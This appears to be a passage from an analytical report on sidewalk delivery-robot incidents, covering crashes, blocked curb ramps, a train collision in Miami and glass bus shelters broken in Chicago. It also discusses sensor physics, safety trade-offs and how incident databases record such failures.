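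Starship denies that the robot fled. According to The Machine Record, the company said telemetry, the data a robot sends back while it works, showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes. In 凤凰网's version, the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes before contacting the support team and leaving the roadway. Read literally, that would mean it blocked the road for all that time after the crash. The first version is more plausible, and the difference may be a translation error.

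The two accounts may be compatible. If police took more than ten minutes to arrive, the robot could have waited ten minutes and still left before they came. Wilkins reported that it continued on its delivery route, which would fit either account. Starship holds the telemetry that could settle the timing.

A robot that waits silently at an accident is of limited use, because people stay to help the injured, exchange details and explain what happened. Someone would have to speak through the robot or come to the scene to do these things, and there is no report of anyone from Starship doing either.

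In both cases, the robot apparently failed to recognize that it had been in an accident with injured people. The evidence is stronger in Arizona, where the robot backed toward a woman lying on the ground. In Tallinn, if Starship is right, the robot or its operators did detect the collision, since the robot moved aside and waited. But the injured people were inside the bus, where the robot's sensors couldn't reach, so even a perfect crash detector would have detected only the collision and not the injuries.

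Collisions with pedestrians are hard for a robot to detect. If a person's leg slows a robot by 0.3 meters per second over a tenth of a second, the deceleration is 3 meters per second squared, the same as in the earlier examples of ordinary braking. Dropping off a curb can produce a bigger jolt. The K5 at Stanford Shopping Center had the same limitation, and its vibration sensor did not register a toddler colliding with it.

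Camera images are a better clue. If a person was standing next to the robot and is now lying beside it, the robot should stop its wheels even if it detected no bump. This requires a detector that recognizes people lying down, who are rare in ordinary street images and may be partly hidden by the robot's own body.

A simple rule would have covered much of this. After any unexplained jolt, or if someone nearby falls, the robot gets out of traffic if necessary, stops, and waits until a person has looked at the video and released it. In Arizona, this would have prevented the second reversal unless an operator caused it. The rule would take staff time, mostly spent on harmless jolts. If 1,000 robots each raise five alerts a day and each alert takes 20 seconds to review, staff would spend about 28 hours a day on reviews, or three and a half full shifts.

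After a collision, a robot must first get out of traffic. Whoever or whatever moved the Tallinn robot to the roadside was right to do so, because a robot that always stopped where it was hit would stay in the path of the next vehicle.

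## Delivery robots that stopped where stopping was dangerous

A robot that stands still cannot drive into anybody, so most delivery robots stop when their software cannot resolve a situation. This works well on a wide sidewalk, where people can walk around them. Humanoids cannot stop this way because they fall over without power, and even wheeled robots can do so safely only in some places. One robot stopped on a curb ramp in Pittsburgh, another in front of a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, and a third on a railway track in Miami.

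### A curb ramp in Pittsburgh

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a four-lane street in her power wheelchair. A Starship robot stood on the curb ramp at the far side. In an essay excerpted by NCDJ (2019), a center for disability journalism, Ackerman wrote that the robot did not cross with the other pedestrians or move as the walk signal was ending. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road, so she drove up the curb beside the ramp. Driving up a curb jolts her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway.

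Ackerman described this on Twitter, and less than two hours later the university paused its robot tests, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Over the summer, a handler had usually walked a few feet behind each robot, but by October the robots were driving alone.

Starship apologized and blamed a mapping error. The company said that its robots should wait behind the ramp, and that it had corrected the map for that intersection and was reviewing all the others. The explanation is plausible, because a waiting point marked a meter or two too far forward would put every robot on the ramp. But it doesn't explain why the robot stayed there throughout the walk signal.

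Ackerman guessed, in a tweet quoted by Food On Demand, that such a robot "hasn't sensed a safe time to cross". If she was right, the people coming toward the robot, including Ackerman, may have kept it in place. It would then have stayed there until she left the crossing, which she could not do until it moved.

A single wrong waiting point cannot explain the other complaints either. Heather Tomko, who also uses a wheelchair, told The Pitt News that a robot in the middle of a sidewalk had blocked her earlier the same day. A third wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, reported a blocked sidewalk earlier that month, according to The Spoon.

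Starship said it had done "positive and thorough" testing with three British disability organizations. Two of them, Guide Dogs and the Royal National Institute of Blind People, mainly serve people with sight loss, so their involvement is weak evidence that the robots suited wheelchair users. Ackerman doubted that a robot could wait anywhere at a crossing without blocking wheelchair users. She may be right about cramped corners, where the space behind the ramp can be the only way along the sidewalk.

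### A mobility scooter in West Hollywood

Mark Chaney, a therapist with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter home on 12 September 2025 when a Serve robot kept getting in his way, and he filmed it with his phone. Chaney and Serve agree that the robot obstructed him and stopped abruptly, and that the scooter then hit it. In Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*, Chaney also said, "then it backed into me". Serve denied that the robot had reversed, according to Particle.news' summary of news coverage, *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*.

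The robot's wheel data could settle the dispute, but Serve has not published it. Both sides may believe their own accounts. If a scooter drives into a stationary robot, the robot can tip forward on its suspension, and the rider may feel a push when it rocks back.

Serve was franker about the moments before the collision. In a statement carried by Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), the company said that a system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had instead put the robot in Chaney's path. The robot then detected a nearby pedestrian and stopped completely, which Serve called its "fail-safe state".

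The collision happened because one protective function moved the robot in front of Chaney and another held it there. Suppose a scooter is moving at 1.5 meters per second, its rider takes 0.7 seconds to react, and it slows by 2 meters per second every second (invented figures). It needs 1.6 meters to stop, so it will hit a robot that cuts in 1 meter ahead and brakes to a halt. Chaney had even less chance of stopping in time because he was accelerating to get around the robot.

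Chaney said his scooter had malfunctioned ever since the collision. His video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks. It also drew death threats and accusations that he had staged the collision for money. He said he had not made the video in order to sue.

Serve promised to improve its robots' navigation, create outreach roles, and set up an Accessibility Council, which Chaney had asked for. There is little evidence of what followed. CES's *Michele Lee*, a speaker page for the January 2026 trade show, lists Lee as Serve's senior manager for public policy and accessibility but does not give a start date. Serve Robotics' *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone* describes meetings with disability advocates and a sponsored event in Los Angeles, but it is undated, so these may have come before the collision. Serve does not appear to have named any council members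 or explained how it changed the prediction software.

### Predicting people who use wheels, crutches or guide dogs

Serve has not said what its software expected Chaney to do. One likely source of trouble is that a scooter cannot step sideways. To shift sideways by a distance *w*, the rider has to steer one way and then back again. If both turns have radius *R*, the scooter moves forward by

$$L = \sqrt{w(4R - w)}$$

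while it does so. With a turning radius of 1.5 meters, a shift of 80 centimeters takes about 2 meters of forward travel. A walker can make the same shift almost on the spot. A robot that stops 1 meter ahead therefore leaves a walker a way past but blocks a scooter, and software that predicts everyone's movement as if they were on foot will miss the difference.

Chaney also said, "Everywhere that I moved, it blocks". Two people who meet in a corridor often block each other by stepping to the same side. If both choose a new side at random at the same moment, they block each other half the time, and three times in a row in one meeting out of eight. People end it with a glance or a word, or by standing still. A robot that replans many times a second may instead follow each of the rider's swerves, which would look deliberate to the rider even though the software is meant to give way. It would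 be safer for the robot to choose one edge of the sidewalk early and stay there than to keep looking for a better path.

Crutches and guide dogs cause other errors. A person on crutches may move forward in bursts, so a speed estimated over a fraction of a second can be badly wrong, and the crutch tips can land well outside the body's outline. Chaney, who walks short distances on crutches, said the jolt could have made him fall if he had been using them.

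Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer, stopped in front of a delivery robot to see what it would do. She had hoped it would detect a pedestrian and roll away, but it halted about a foot from her guide dog's nose and stayed there (Girma, 2020). Neither a flashing light nor a spoken warning from the robot would have helped her.

An average error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose a predictor is wrong about 1% of walkers and 20% of scooter users, and one pedestrian in 200 uses a scooter. Its overall error rate is 1.1%, barely above the 1% it would be if scooter users were as easy to predict as walkers. An engineer has to measure the groups separately to find the problem.

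### Fifteen minutes on a railway track in Miami

On the evening of 15 January 2026, a Coco Robotics delivery robot stopped on a railway crossing in Miami, and a Brightline passenger train destroyed it. Guillermo Dapelo, a passerby who filmed the collision, estimated that the robot had been on the track for about 15 minutes, according to Fox Business' *SEE IT* (2026). Nobody was hurt. *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (Knese, 2026) reported a temporary stop on the line, but placed the accident in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday. Other accounts agree on Miami and Thursday.

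Coco said the robot had suffered "a rare hardware failure" while crossing and was not carrying an order. If that is right, the software did not cause the stop and could not have moved the robot off the tracks. A dead motor could strand any electric vehicle in the same way. Two monitors nevertheless treat the collision as an AI failure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) files it under a machine-assigned label for lack of capability or robustness, and the AI-written summary in OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* attributes it to an AI system's malfunction.

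Coco said its robots had crossed the same tracks several times a day during more than a year in the city, as evidence that such a failure was rare. If "several" means five, that is about 1,800 crossings a year. One breakdown in 1,800 crossings is a poor record on railway tracks, though it would be unremarkable on a sidewalk.

Dapelo said that an Uber Eats driver had told Coco where the robot was, and that the train came within minutes. Coco says human "safety pilots" watch its robots in real time, so its staff should have known about the breakdown before the driver's call. The company has not said when its staff noticed or whether anyone warned the railway.

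That warning mattered more than anything Coco could do to the robot. A train traveling at 100 kilometers per hour that slows by 1 meter per second every second needs nearly 390 meters to stop, and at night its driver may not see a small robot until the train is much closer. A phone call can warn the railway while the train is still miles away. American crossings have a blue sign with an emergency number for this purpose, and 15 minutes is plenty of time to call it.

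The robot was too light to do much damage to a train, but people could still have been hurt. Passengers can fall when a train brakes hard, debris can hit bystanders, and someone may walk onto the track to drag the robot away. In a crash investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Brightline train struck an SUV that had stopped on the track. Both people in the SUV died, and debris hit another car.

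Two weeks after the Miami collision, a Florida congressman asked the NTSB whether the accident had triggered its reporting rules, whether it would investigate, and how to prevent similar accidents (Patronis, 2026). The NTSB does not appear to have published an answer. In *Congressman wants answers on train-vs.-delivery-robot incident*, the trade magazine Trains noted that most people had treated the video as material for jokes (Lassen, 2026). One of its readers recalled a freight train hitting a delivery robot in Oregon a few years earlier.

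Coco promised to review the accident but does not appear to have published the result. Miami Beach adopted regulations in February that require companies to actively monitor their robots, according to Miami Today's *Miami Beach puts delivery robots on shorter leash* (2026).

A broader draft followed in July. Miami-Dade County's *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026) would forbid robots to stop in crosswalks or block curb ramps. A robot that lost contact with its operator would have to stop automatically, but not in a prohibited area. The draft correctly recognizes that whether stopping is safe depends on where the robot stops. However, it does not mention railway tracks, and it gives companies six hours to remove a broken robot, while the one in Miami reportedly stood on the track for 15 minutes. The plan has since stalled because it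 would cost more than its fees would raise, which county code does not allow, according to Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026).

### Comparing stopping, continuing and backing away

In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) define the impact of a robot failure as the probability of a harmful interaction multiplied by its severity. They developed this measure for household robots and tested it in simulation, but it can also be used to compare a delivery robot's options.

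In this example, a broken bone counts as 10 and a death as 1,000. All the figures below are invented and are for a robot that can still drive.

| Where the robot is | Stop | Continue | Back away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide sidewalk, person close ahead | 1/1,000 × 10 = 0.01 | 1/50 × 10 = 0.2 | 1/200 × 10 = 0.05 |
| Curb ramp, wheelchair user still in the road | 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 | 1/20 × 10 = 0.5 | 1/200 × 10 = 0.05 |
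| Railway track, robot almost across | 1/2,000 × 1,000 = 0.5 | 1/500 × 10 = 0.02 | 1/200 × 10 = 0.05 |

On the sidewalk, stopping is the best choice, and the main danger is that somebody trips over the robot. On the ramp, the robot should back away, because stopping can leave a person in front of moving cars. On the track, it should keep going, though backing away might be better if it had only just reached the rails. The figure for stopping on the track is based on assumed chances of one in ten that a train arrives before help does and one in 200 that such a collision kills somebody.

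Stopping is a hundred times worse on the ramp than on the sidewalk, even though the robot does the same thing. The ranking of the choices also stays the same if the figures are far off. On the ramp, backing away is better than stopping until the chance of breaking a bone of someone behind the robot reaches one in ten. That chance is never zero. Trudy Perez's lawsuit, for example, alleges harm from a reversing robot in Arizona.

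A robot with a dead motor has no such choice, so the company has to consider the danger before the robot reaches the track. Nguyen and colleagues' planner does this by adding up, over a whole route, the cost of each movement and the harm that a failure at that point would cause:

$$\sum_t \left[ V_t + w\,P_t S_t \right]$$

Here *V* is the cost of moving, *P* the probability of harm if the robot fails at that moment, *S* the severity of that harm, and *w* the weight given to safety. The full version adds up the harm for each part of the robot and each person or object nearby. With a high enough *w*, the planner sends the robot on a detour around a railway, or at least has it cross where there are fewer tracks.

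The formula leaves out the probability that the robot fails, which amounts to assuming that a breakdown is equally likely everywhere. This may understate the danger of a railway crossing, because the rails and the gaps beside them jolt a small robot's wheels.

### What a robot needs to detect

To choose well, the robot first needs an accurate position. Suppose it has stopped near a corner and its software cannot tell whether it is on the ramp or on the sidewalk beside it. If *q* is the probability that it is on the ramp, the expected harm of staying put is

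$$0.01(1-q) + q$$

This exceeds the 0.05 for backing away once *q* passes about 4%. A robot should therefore move even if it calculates only a 10% chance that it is on the ramp. An accurate position estimate helps only if the map is also right, and according to Starship, the map in Pittsburgh was wrong.

The robot also needs to detect who is approaching and whether that person has another way past. A wheelchair heading for a ramp is a strong clue that its user has no other way, and the robot usually has time to respond. At 1 meter per second, a wheelchair takes about 13 seconds to cross a 13-meter, four-lane street. A robot reversing at half a meter per second can back up 2 meters in 4 seconds if its rear sensors show a clear path.

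Finally, it needs to estimate how long the place will stay safe, using the pedestrian signal, the crossing bells or a railway timetable. A remote operator can supply much of this information, but software that counts every stop as a success may never alert one. Under its own safety rules, the robot on Ackerman's ramp was probably just waiting at a crossing. A useful rule would be to alert an operator whenever a robot stands still on a ramp, crossing or track for more than a few seconds.

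### Why people who cannot step aside carry most of the risk

If a robot 60 centimeters wide stops in the middle of a sidewalk 1.5 meters wide, it leaves 45 centimeters on each side. Most people on foot can turn sideways and squeeze through, or step off the curb, but a wheelchair user can do neither. If the robot stops against one edge instead, the gap is 90 centimeters, which is enough for most wheelchairs.

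Robots also tend to get stuck where disabled people already have the fewest alternatives. Streetsblog USA (2022) described trials in which cracked or blocked sidewalks kept robots out of a Pittsburgh neighborhood, obstructions tipped some over in San Jose, and robots in Detroit struggled to cross a wide road because the walk signal was too short. Missing ramps and narrow sidewalks also stop wheelchairs, and a robot that breaks down at a corner's only usable ramp blocks the one route wheelchair users had left.

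Florida law gives a delivery robot the rights and duties of a pedestrian, but requires it to yield to people and not "unreasonably interfere" with them, according to the Florida Senate's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2024). The comparison is generous to the robot, because a person standing on a ramp will normally move when a wheelchair approaches or its user asks, and a robot may not.

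Some of the people most exposed to this risk also cannot use the service. Tomko told The Pitt News that she could not have collected an order from Starship's robots because they were several feet below her reach.

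## Two delivery robots that broke glass bus shelters in Chicago

In March 2026, two delivery robots in Chicago drove through the glass walls of bus shelters, unlike the robots in Pittsburgh, West Hollywood and Miami, which caused trouble by standing still. A Serve robot hit a shelter in the West Town neighborhood on Sunday, March 22, and a Coco robot hit one in Old Town on Tuesday, March 24. Neither crash hurt anybody, but only because nobody was waiting behind the glass.

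Serve said its robot crashed because all three of its sensor systems missed the glass at the same time. Coco said dull light had hidden the glass and a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter.

### The two crashes

*There's Something Incredibly Weird About Two Delivery Robots Crashing Through Glass* (Landymore, 2026) describes security video of the West Town crash. In the video, the robot, which Serve calls Nasir, drives around a glass panel with an advertisement, then swerves back into the shelter and hits a panel with no advertisement.

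The video is close to a controlled experiment because the robot, the shelter and the light were the same, and the robot avoided the panel with the advertisement. It therefore supports Serve's claim that the robot didn't detect the glass. That would explain why the robot didn't stop, but Serve hasn't explained why it turned toward the glass. The planner may have been returning the robot to its route after passing the advertisement and treated the space between two posts as the shortest way back.

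Popular Science reported that one robot stood still for a few moments and then backed up several feet. Other videos show it driving away and shedding glass onto the sidewalk. It would have been better for the robot to stay there until someone could sweep up the glass. The other, a Coco robot, was standing still among the broken glass when a bystander filmed it. Coco said the crash was its first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles.

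Accounts disagree about when each crash happened, which matters because both explanations involve visibility. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), posted by a University of Pennsylvania robotics group, puts the Serve crash at about 4 p.m. and the Coco crash at about 8:30 a.m. These times are probably swapped. Bayard Elfvin, who supplied the security video, said the Serve crash happened on Sunday morning, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. The local news site Block Club Chicago put the Coco crash at about 4 p.m., according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026). Popular Science dated the Serve crash to Monday, but a bystander had already filmed the aftermath on Sunday, according to Fox 5 DC's *Viral videos show Chicago delivery robots after shattering glass*.

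The GRASP Lab article also describes the weather at both crashes as cloudy and about 35°F (2°C). If the reporter looked up the weather for the swapped hours, those readings may be wrong too. Coco mentioned dull light, which supports the report of clouds on Tuesday, but the light on Sunday morning is less certain.

Two such crashes in three days are weak evidence of a shared cause. The weather or freshly washed glass, for example, may have made shelters harder to detect that week. Both companies had been operating in Chicago for about six months by then. If each had hit one shelter on a random day in that period, the chance of the crashes falling within two days of each other would be about 3%. The evidence is weak because nobody would have done this calculation if the crashes had been months apart.

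### Why clear glass registers as open space

When light or sound meets a surface squarely, the share that bounces back is

$$R = \left(\frac{r-1}{r+1}\right)^2$$

For light, *r* is the ratio of how much the two materials slow it down. Between air and glass, *r* is about 1.5, so each surface of a pane reflects about 4% of the light and the whole pane about 8%. *TOPGN* (Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) similarly states that more than 90% passes through.

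Most of a lidar pulse passes through a glass pane, hits whatever is behind it and returns, so the software records the distance to the wall across the sidewalk. Mapping software usually also marks the space along the beam as empty, which makes the way through the glass appear clear.

The reflected 8% seldom gets back to the sensor, because glass reflects like a mirror. If a pane 2 meters ahead is turned 5 degrees from head-on, the reflected pulse passes 35 centimeters to one side of the sensor. Only a beam that meets the glass almost at a right angle returns. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) shows this return in depth images as a small bright speckle in an empty area. For a robot driving toward a pane at 45 degrees, the speckle is off to one side, and software may discard it as noise.

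Cameras have a related problem. Almost anything can appear behind a pane, so the glass looks much like its surroundings, as Mei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t Hit Me! Glass Detection in Real-world Scenes*, explained. A stereo camera measures distance by finding the same detail in two pictures and calculating

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where *f* is a property of the lens in pixels, *B* the distance between the two cameras and *d* how far the detail shifts from one picture to the other. Clear glass has no surface texture for the software to match, as the robotics engineer Ashish Deelip Ghatge points out in The Food Institute's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Chicago Bus Shelters*. The software matches details behind the glass instead. With cameras 10 centimeters apart and an *f* of 700 pixels, a surface 2 meters away would shift by 35 pixels and a brick wall 10 meters away by 7. Through a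 clean pane, the software measures 7 pixels and calculates that the nearest surface is 10 meters away.

A neural network can learn to recognize glass from frames, smudges and reflections. But reflections may be faint under a gray sky, and an empty frame looks like an open doorway.

### Dirt, rain and ultrasound

Dust and snow on glass scatter light in all directions, so some of it returns to the sensor at almost any angle. In one of Weerakoon and colleagues' tests, lidar detected a glass wall as an ordinary obstacle because the glass was dusty. Rain or a window cleaner can remove the dust and make the glass harder for lidar to detect.

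Vijay Kumar, the University of Pennsylvania's dean of engineering, guessed that a seasonal change in light and reflections had contributed to the Chicago crashes. He said winter dirt and snow make shelters easier to detect, while rain can make the glass clear again. But Serve's robots had arrived in September, before the snow, so they had presumably passed many clean shelters without hitting one.

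Ultrasound avoids the problem of transparency. For sound, *r* is the ratio of the two materials' acoustic impedances, which are their densities multiplied by the speed of sound in them. Between air and glass, *r* is about 30,000, so by the formula a clean pane reflects more than 99.9% of the sound, about as much as a concrete wall does.

Hopkins, Kumar and colleagues put a time-of-flight camera and an ultrasonic sensor on a 280-gram drone. The ultrasonic sensor measures the distance to the glass, and the software ignores anything much farther away, which makes the speckle easier to find. They tested the system on a pane with objects behind it. When the drone approached head-on, the system found 80% of the glass it should have found, compared with 66% without ultrasound. At an angle of just 5 degrees, it found 41% with or without ultrasound.

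The researchers attribute the lack of improvement partly to where the speckle happened to fall in those tests, but they warn that a fixed ultrasonic sensor becomes less reliable as the angle grows. On a building floor where glass surrounded a central area, recall was only 50%, largely because objects stood too close behind several panes.

Whether ultrasound's range is long enough for avoiding collisions in real time depends on the robot's speed, although Weerakoon and colleagues considered it too short. The drone's sensor reaches 5 meters. On the braking figures used for the sidewalk robots, a robot needs 1.5 meters to stop from 5 miles per hour, Coco's top speed, and 5.5 meters to stop from 11 miles per hour, the top speed of Serve's newest model. If the pane faced it squarely enough, the same sensor could therefore detect the glass in time for a Coco robot to stop from full speed, but not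 for Serve's newest model to do so.

### What researchers had published before the crashes

Mei and colleagues warned in 2020 that "a robot may crash into a glass wall". Hopkins and colleagues cite earlier work on the problem, from 2010 on mirrors in lidar scans and from 2017 on transparent surfaces. *Using Lidar Intensity for Robot Navigation* (2023) still called glass "a formidable challenge" for camera systems.

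Weerakoon and colleagues measured how often glass and other transparent obstacles stopped a small wheeled robot from reaching its goal. They ran each method ten times in each of five settings. With a standard planner and a flat laser scan, the robot never reached its goal in four settings and reached it twice in the fifth. When it used neural networks to detect glass in camera images, it did better in some settings, with at most five successes in ten runs, but it failed every time outdoors in low light.

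The researchers' own method searched for a bright patch at the lidar's height with little above or below it, then treated a short line through the patch as a wall. It succeeded in six to ten out of ten attempts. The researchers chose difficult settings, so the figures are a poor guide to an average street, but they show that a robot with working lidar could repeatedly fail around glass.

Some researchers doubted that remote sensing alone was enough to detect glass. In *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025), a drone gently touches a suspected pane to check whether it is there.

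The GRASP Lab article describes the Chicago crashes as edge cases. The exact angle and light may have been rare, but bus shelters with clear walls are common on city sidewalks.

### The arithmetic of layered safeguards

Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, described the company's safeguards as a "Swiss cheese" approach. In this model from accident research, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. "Usually when one fails the others catch that failure," Kashani said.

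Suppose each of three sensors misses one obstacle in 100. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle only once in a million times. But clear glass can cause a common-cause failure, much as a splash of mud can. If it makes up a share *g* of all obstacles and defeats all three sensors together half the time, the chance of a complete miss becomes

$$P = (1-g)\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + \frac{g}{2}$$

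If one obstacle in 1,000 is clear glass, *P* is about one in 2,000, or 500 times the original figure. Almost all of that comes from the second term, so the risk depends mainly on how common clear glass is. Even if only one obstacle in 500,000 were clear glass, the chance of a complete miss would double.

Testing the sensors separately would hardly reveal this, because each one's overall miss rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.05%. An engineer who multiplied the three new rates together would still get roughly one in a million, which is more than 400 times too low. To find the problem, someone has to test all three sensors on the same panes and count how often they fail together.

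Adding a fourth sensor that also relies on light would leave the glass term almost unchanged. An ultrasonic sensor that missed one pane in five, independently of the others, would cut it to a fifth of its value. But ultrasound and lidar both work worst when a smooth pane stands at an angle, so their misses would not be fully independent.

Serve does not appear to have said which three sensor systems failed. If one of them was ultrasonic, the glass's transparency can't explain why it missed the pane. A likelier cause would be the pane's angle or software that discarded the echo.

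Kashani called the triple failure unusual, but it may happen more often than crashes do. A robot that fails to detect a pane usually drives past it, because its route runs along the sidewalk. It crashes only if it also turns toward the glass. Months of driving past shelters without a crash therefore do not show that the robots were detecting the panes. After the West Town crash, CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* showed another company's robot driving along the same stretch without trouble, but a robot that could not detect glass would probably have done the same.

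### The operator's decision in Old Town

Carl Hansen, Coco's head of safety and government relations, blamed "a combination of environmental conditions and operator judgment". He said the weather had dulled the light and the operator had decided to steer around a shelter post and through the shelter. The company had already ruled out a positioning error after people online wondered whether its new navigation system was responsible.

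Hansen also said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction". That is compatible with his statement that the glass was hard for the sensors to detect, because a sensor can work as designed and still miss clear glass. But he put more of the blame on the operator than the rest of his account supports.

The operator probably saw a flat video image of two posts with empty space between them. If so, the dull light hid the glass from both the operator and the software. The same problem may have occurred at the red light in Tallinn.

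Still, the operator presumably knew, whatever the light, that bus shelters have walls. Coco has since told its operators never to drive through a shelter, "regardless of perceived visibility". Hansen said the company had "reinforced that protocol", but it is unclear whether the rule existed before the crash. If it did not, the fault lies at least partly in Coco's instructions. The company does not appear to have published the operator's video or said how many robots the operator was watching.

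A person always monitors each Coco robot, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026). Robots from both companies still crashed. Serve's software detected no obstacle, so nothing would have prompted it to request help.

### Whether the fixes cover other glass

Serve quickly changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. Slower driving softens any impact and gives the sensors more time to pick up a reflection. But it doesn't make the glass easier to detect from a given spot, and the change works only where the robot has a shelter on its map or recognizes one.

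Besides triggering slower driving, a map could mark each shelter's walls as solid. The planner would then avoid them whatever the sensors detected, provided the robot's position was accurate to within a few tens of centimeters. Serve has not said whether it does this. The same method would work for shopfronts, which stay in one place and follow the outline of a building, but not for a glass door that swings out over the sidewalk or a glass screen that a café puts out in the morning.

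Freestanding glass panes are a particular danger because they have open ground on both sides, so a planner can find a route that looks good but goes straight through them. A sidewalk robot rarely needs to enter the room behind a shopfront window. But delivery robots wait outside restaurants on every order, so they still spend a lot of time near glass doors and windows.

Coco's instruction works well for bus shelters because operators can follow it without seeing the glass. It does not cover the café screen, which can look just like the shelter on video. A broader rule would forbid steering between two posts until somebody has walked through the gap. Coco could also have its software block any command to enter a mapped shelter, so that safety would not depend on operators remembering the rule.

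Only better detection would help robots avoid glass that is not mapped or covered by a rule. Serve says it has improved how its system interprets glass and is updating its software and its next generation of hardware. It does not appear to have published details or data on how often its robots miss glass, although it was still expanding in Chicago in December, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). Extra sensors such as ultrasound or thermal cameras can help, but they add cost and complexity, according to *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026).

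Recent research suggests what such an upgrade might achieve. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision model to find glass in camera images, then works out each pane's position from lidar measurements of the surrounding frame. Across nine large scenes in and around buildings, the system mapped 82% to 85% of the glass, while earlier methods given the same images mapped at most 61%. A robot can avoid a pane after detecting only part of it, but some panes may be missing from the map entirely.

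More sensitive detection also creates false walls. Guo and colleagues also count it as a failure when the software marks empty space as blocked, since a robot that treats every gap as glass can't get anywhere. Weerakoon and colleagues saw this at a doorway with one glass door closed and the other open. Their software sometimes extended the closed door across the open one, and the robot froze in front of it. A delivery robot that did the same outside a restaurant would block the entrance.

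## What the public record can and cannot measure

A delivery robot that freezes in a doorway rarely makes the news, but one that smashes a bus shelter may. The number of published incidents therefore depends on how often people report failures as well as how often robots fail. This problem is much smaller for driverless cars in the United States, where companies must report crashes to the federal government. For sidewalk robots, the public relies mostly on journalists, police, bystanders with phones, and databases that compile what they publish.

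### How a failure enters a database

According to the AI Incident Database's own history, its early compilers found incidents by searching Google and opening promising links from the first three pages of results. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that by September 2024, the database's human editors had recorded more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000 reports. That is about four reports per incident, so counting reports instead of incidents gives extra weight to the widely reported ones.

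*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current criteria for admission. Editors look for a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. They also ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. The train collision in Miami may not qualify if Coco is right that a hardware failure caused it.

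When a robot moves dangerously, the event counts as near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. This rule makes sense for an archive of harm, but it excludes many failures that matter for robustness. For example, a hundred unexplained stops at crossings could be the first sign of a perception fault, but normally none of them would qualify.

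Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English. Its coverage can also be thin. In August 2026, its *Serve Robotics* page listed three incidents: a robot that rolled through a crime scene, a robotaxi's collision with a Serve robot, and the Chicago shelter crash. The page did not list Mark Chaney's mobility-scooter collision, although his video received millions of views. Editors may have filed that collision elsewhere.

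The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors. A news service groups articles by event, and language models sort the events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. Another model summarizes each event from three of its articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another.

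The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to misclassify later articles as separate events. Many robot failures take longer than four days to explain. Knightscope published its account of the Stanford collision after six days and took longer to explain the fall into the fountain. Such a monitor could miss these explanations or count them as new accidents.

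The sorting can also go wrong. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* describes injuries involving Serve and Coco robots in its summary, including a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone. But the machine-written reason for the label is about humanoid robots, and according to it no harm occurred. The entry also combines several events, so someone counting entries would count all these injuries as one event.

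Automated severity ratings need similar caution. Spot checks of a classification tool described by the AI Incident Database suggested that the tool's ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving commercial robots, requires news reports from two independent web domains but accepts a single document from a regulator or court. For example, its entry *Employee's Finger Is Amputated During Maintenance On Robot* relies on one federal workplace report from 2018. The rule keeps out many rumors, but it also makes a workplace injury with an official file easier to include than a sidewalk injury that only one local newspaper covered.

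Reports on different websites may come from the same source. The Machine Record cites four press sources and no official document for the Tallinn bus crash. If several outlets repeat the same statement from the bus company, the extra reports add little evidence.

### Police reports, videos and robot logs

Police usually write a report only if somebody contacts them, and the report records what officers could find out at the time. A tally based on police reports would count Trudy Perez's fall in Arizona as a minor injury, even if it fractured her spine, as her lawsuit alleges.

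Bystander videos record events that nobody reports to police, but they often don't show which system was involved or what caused the event. In July 2026 a Moscow Telegram channel posted a video of a delivery robot hitting a parked car, turning around and driving on along the sidewalk. The robot's operator had not commented when Российская газета's *В Москве робот-доставщик впервые скрылся с места ДТП* (2026) appeared. A Serve robot had driven away from a broken bus shelter in Chicago that March, so the newspaper was wrong to call the Moscow collision the first time in history that a robot had left the scene of an accident.

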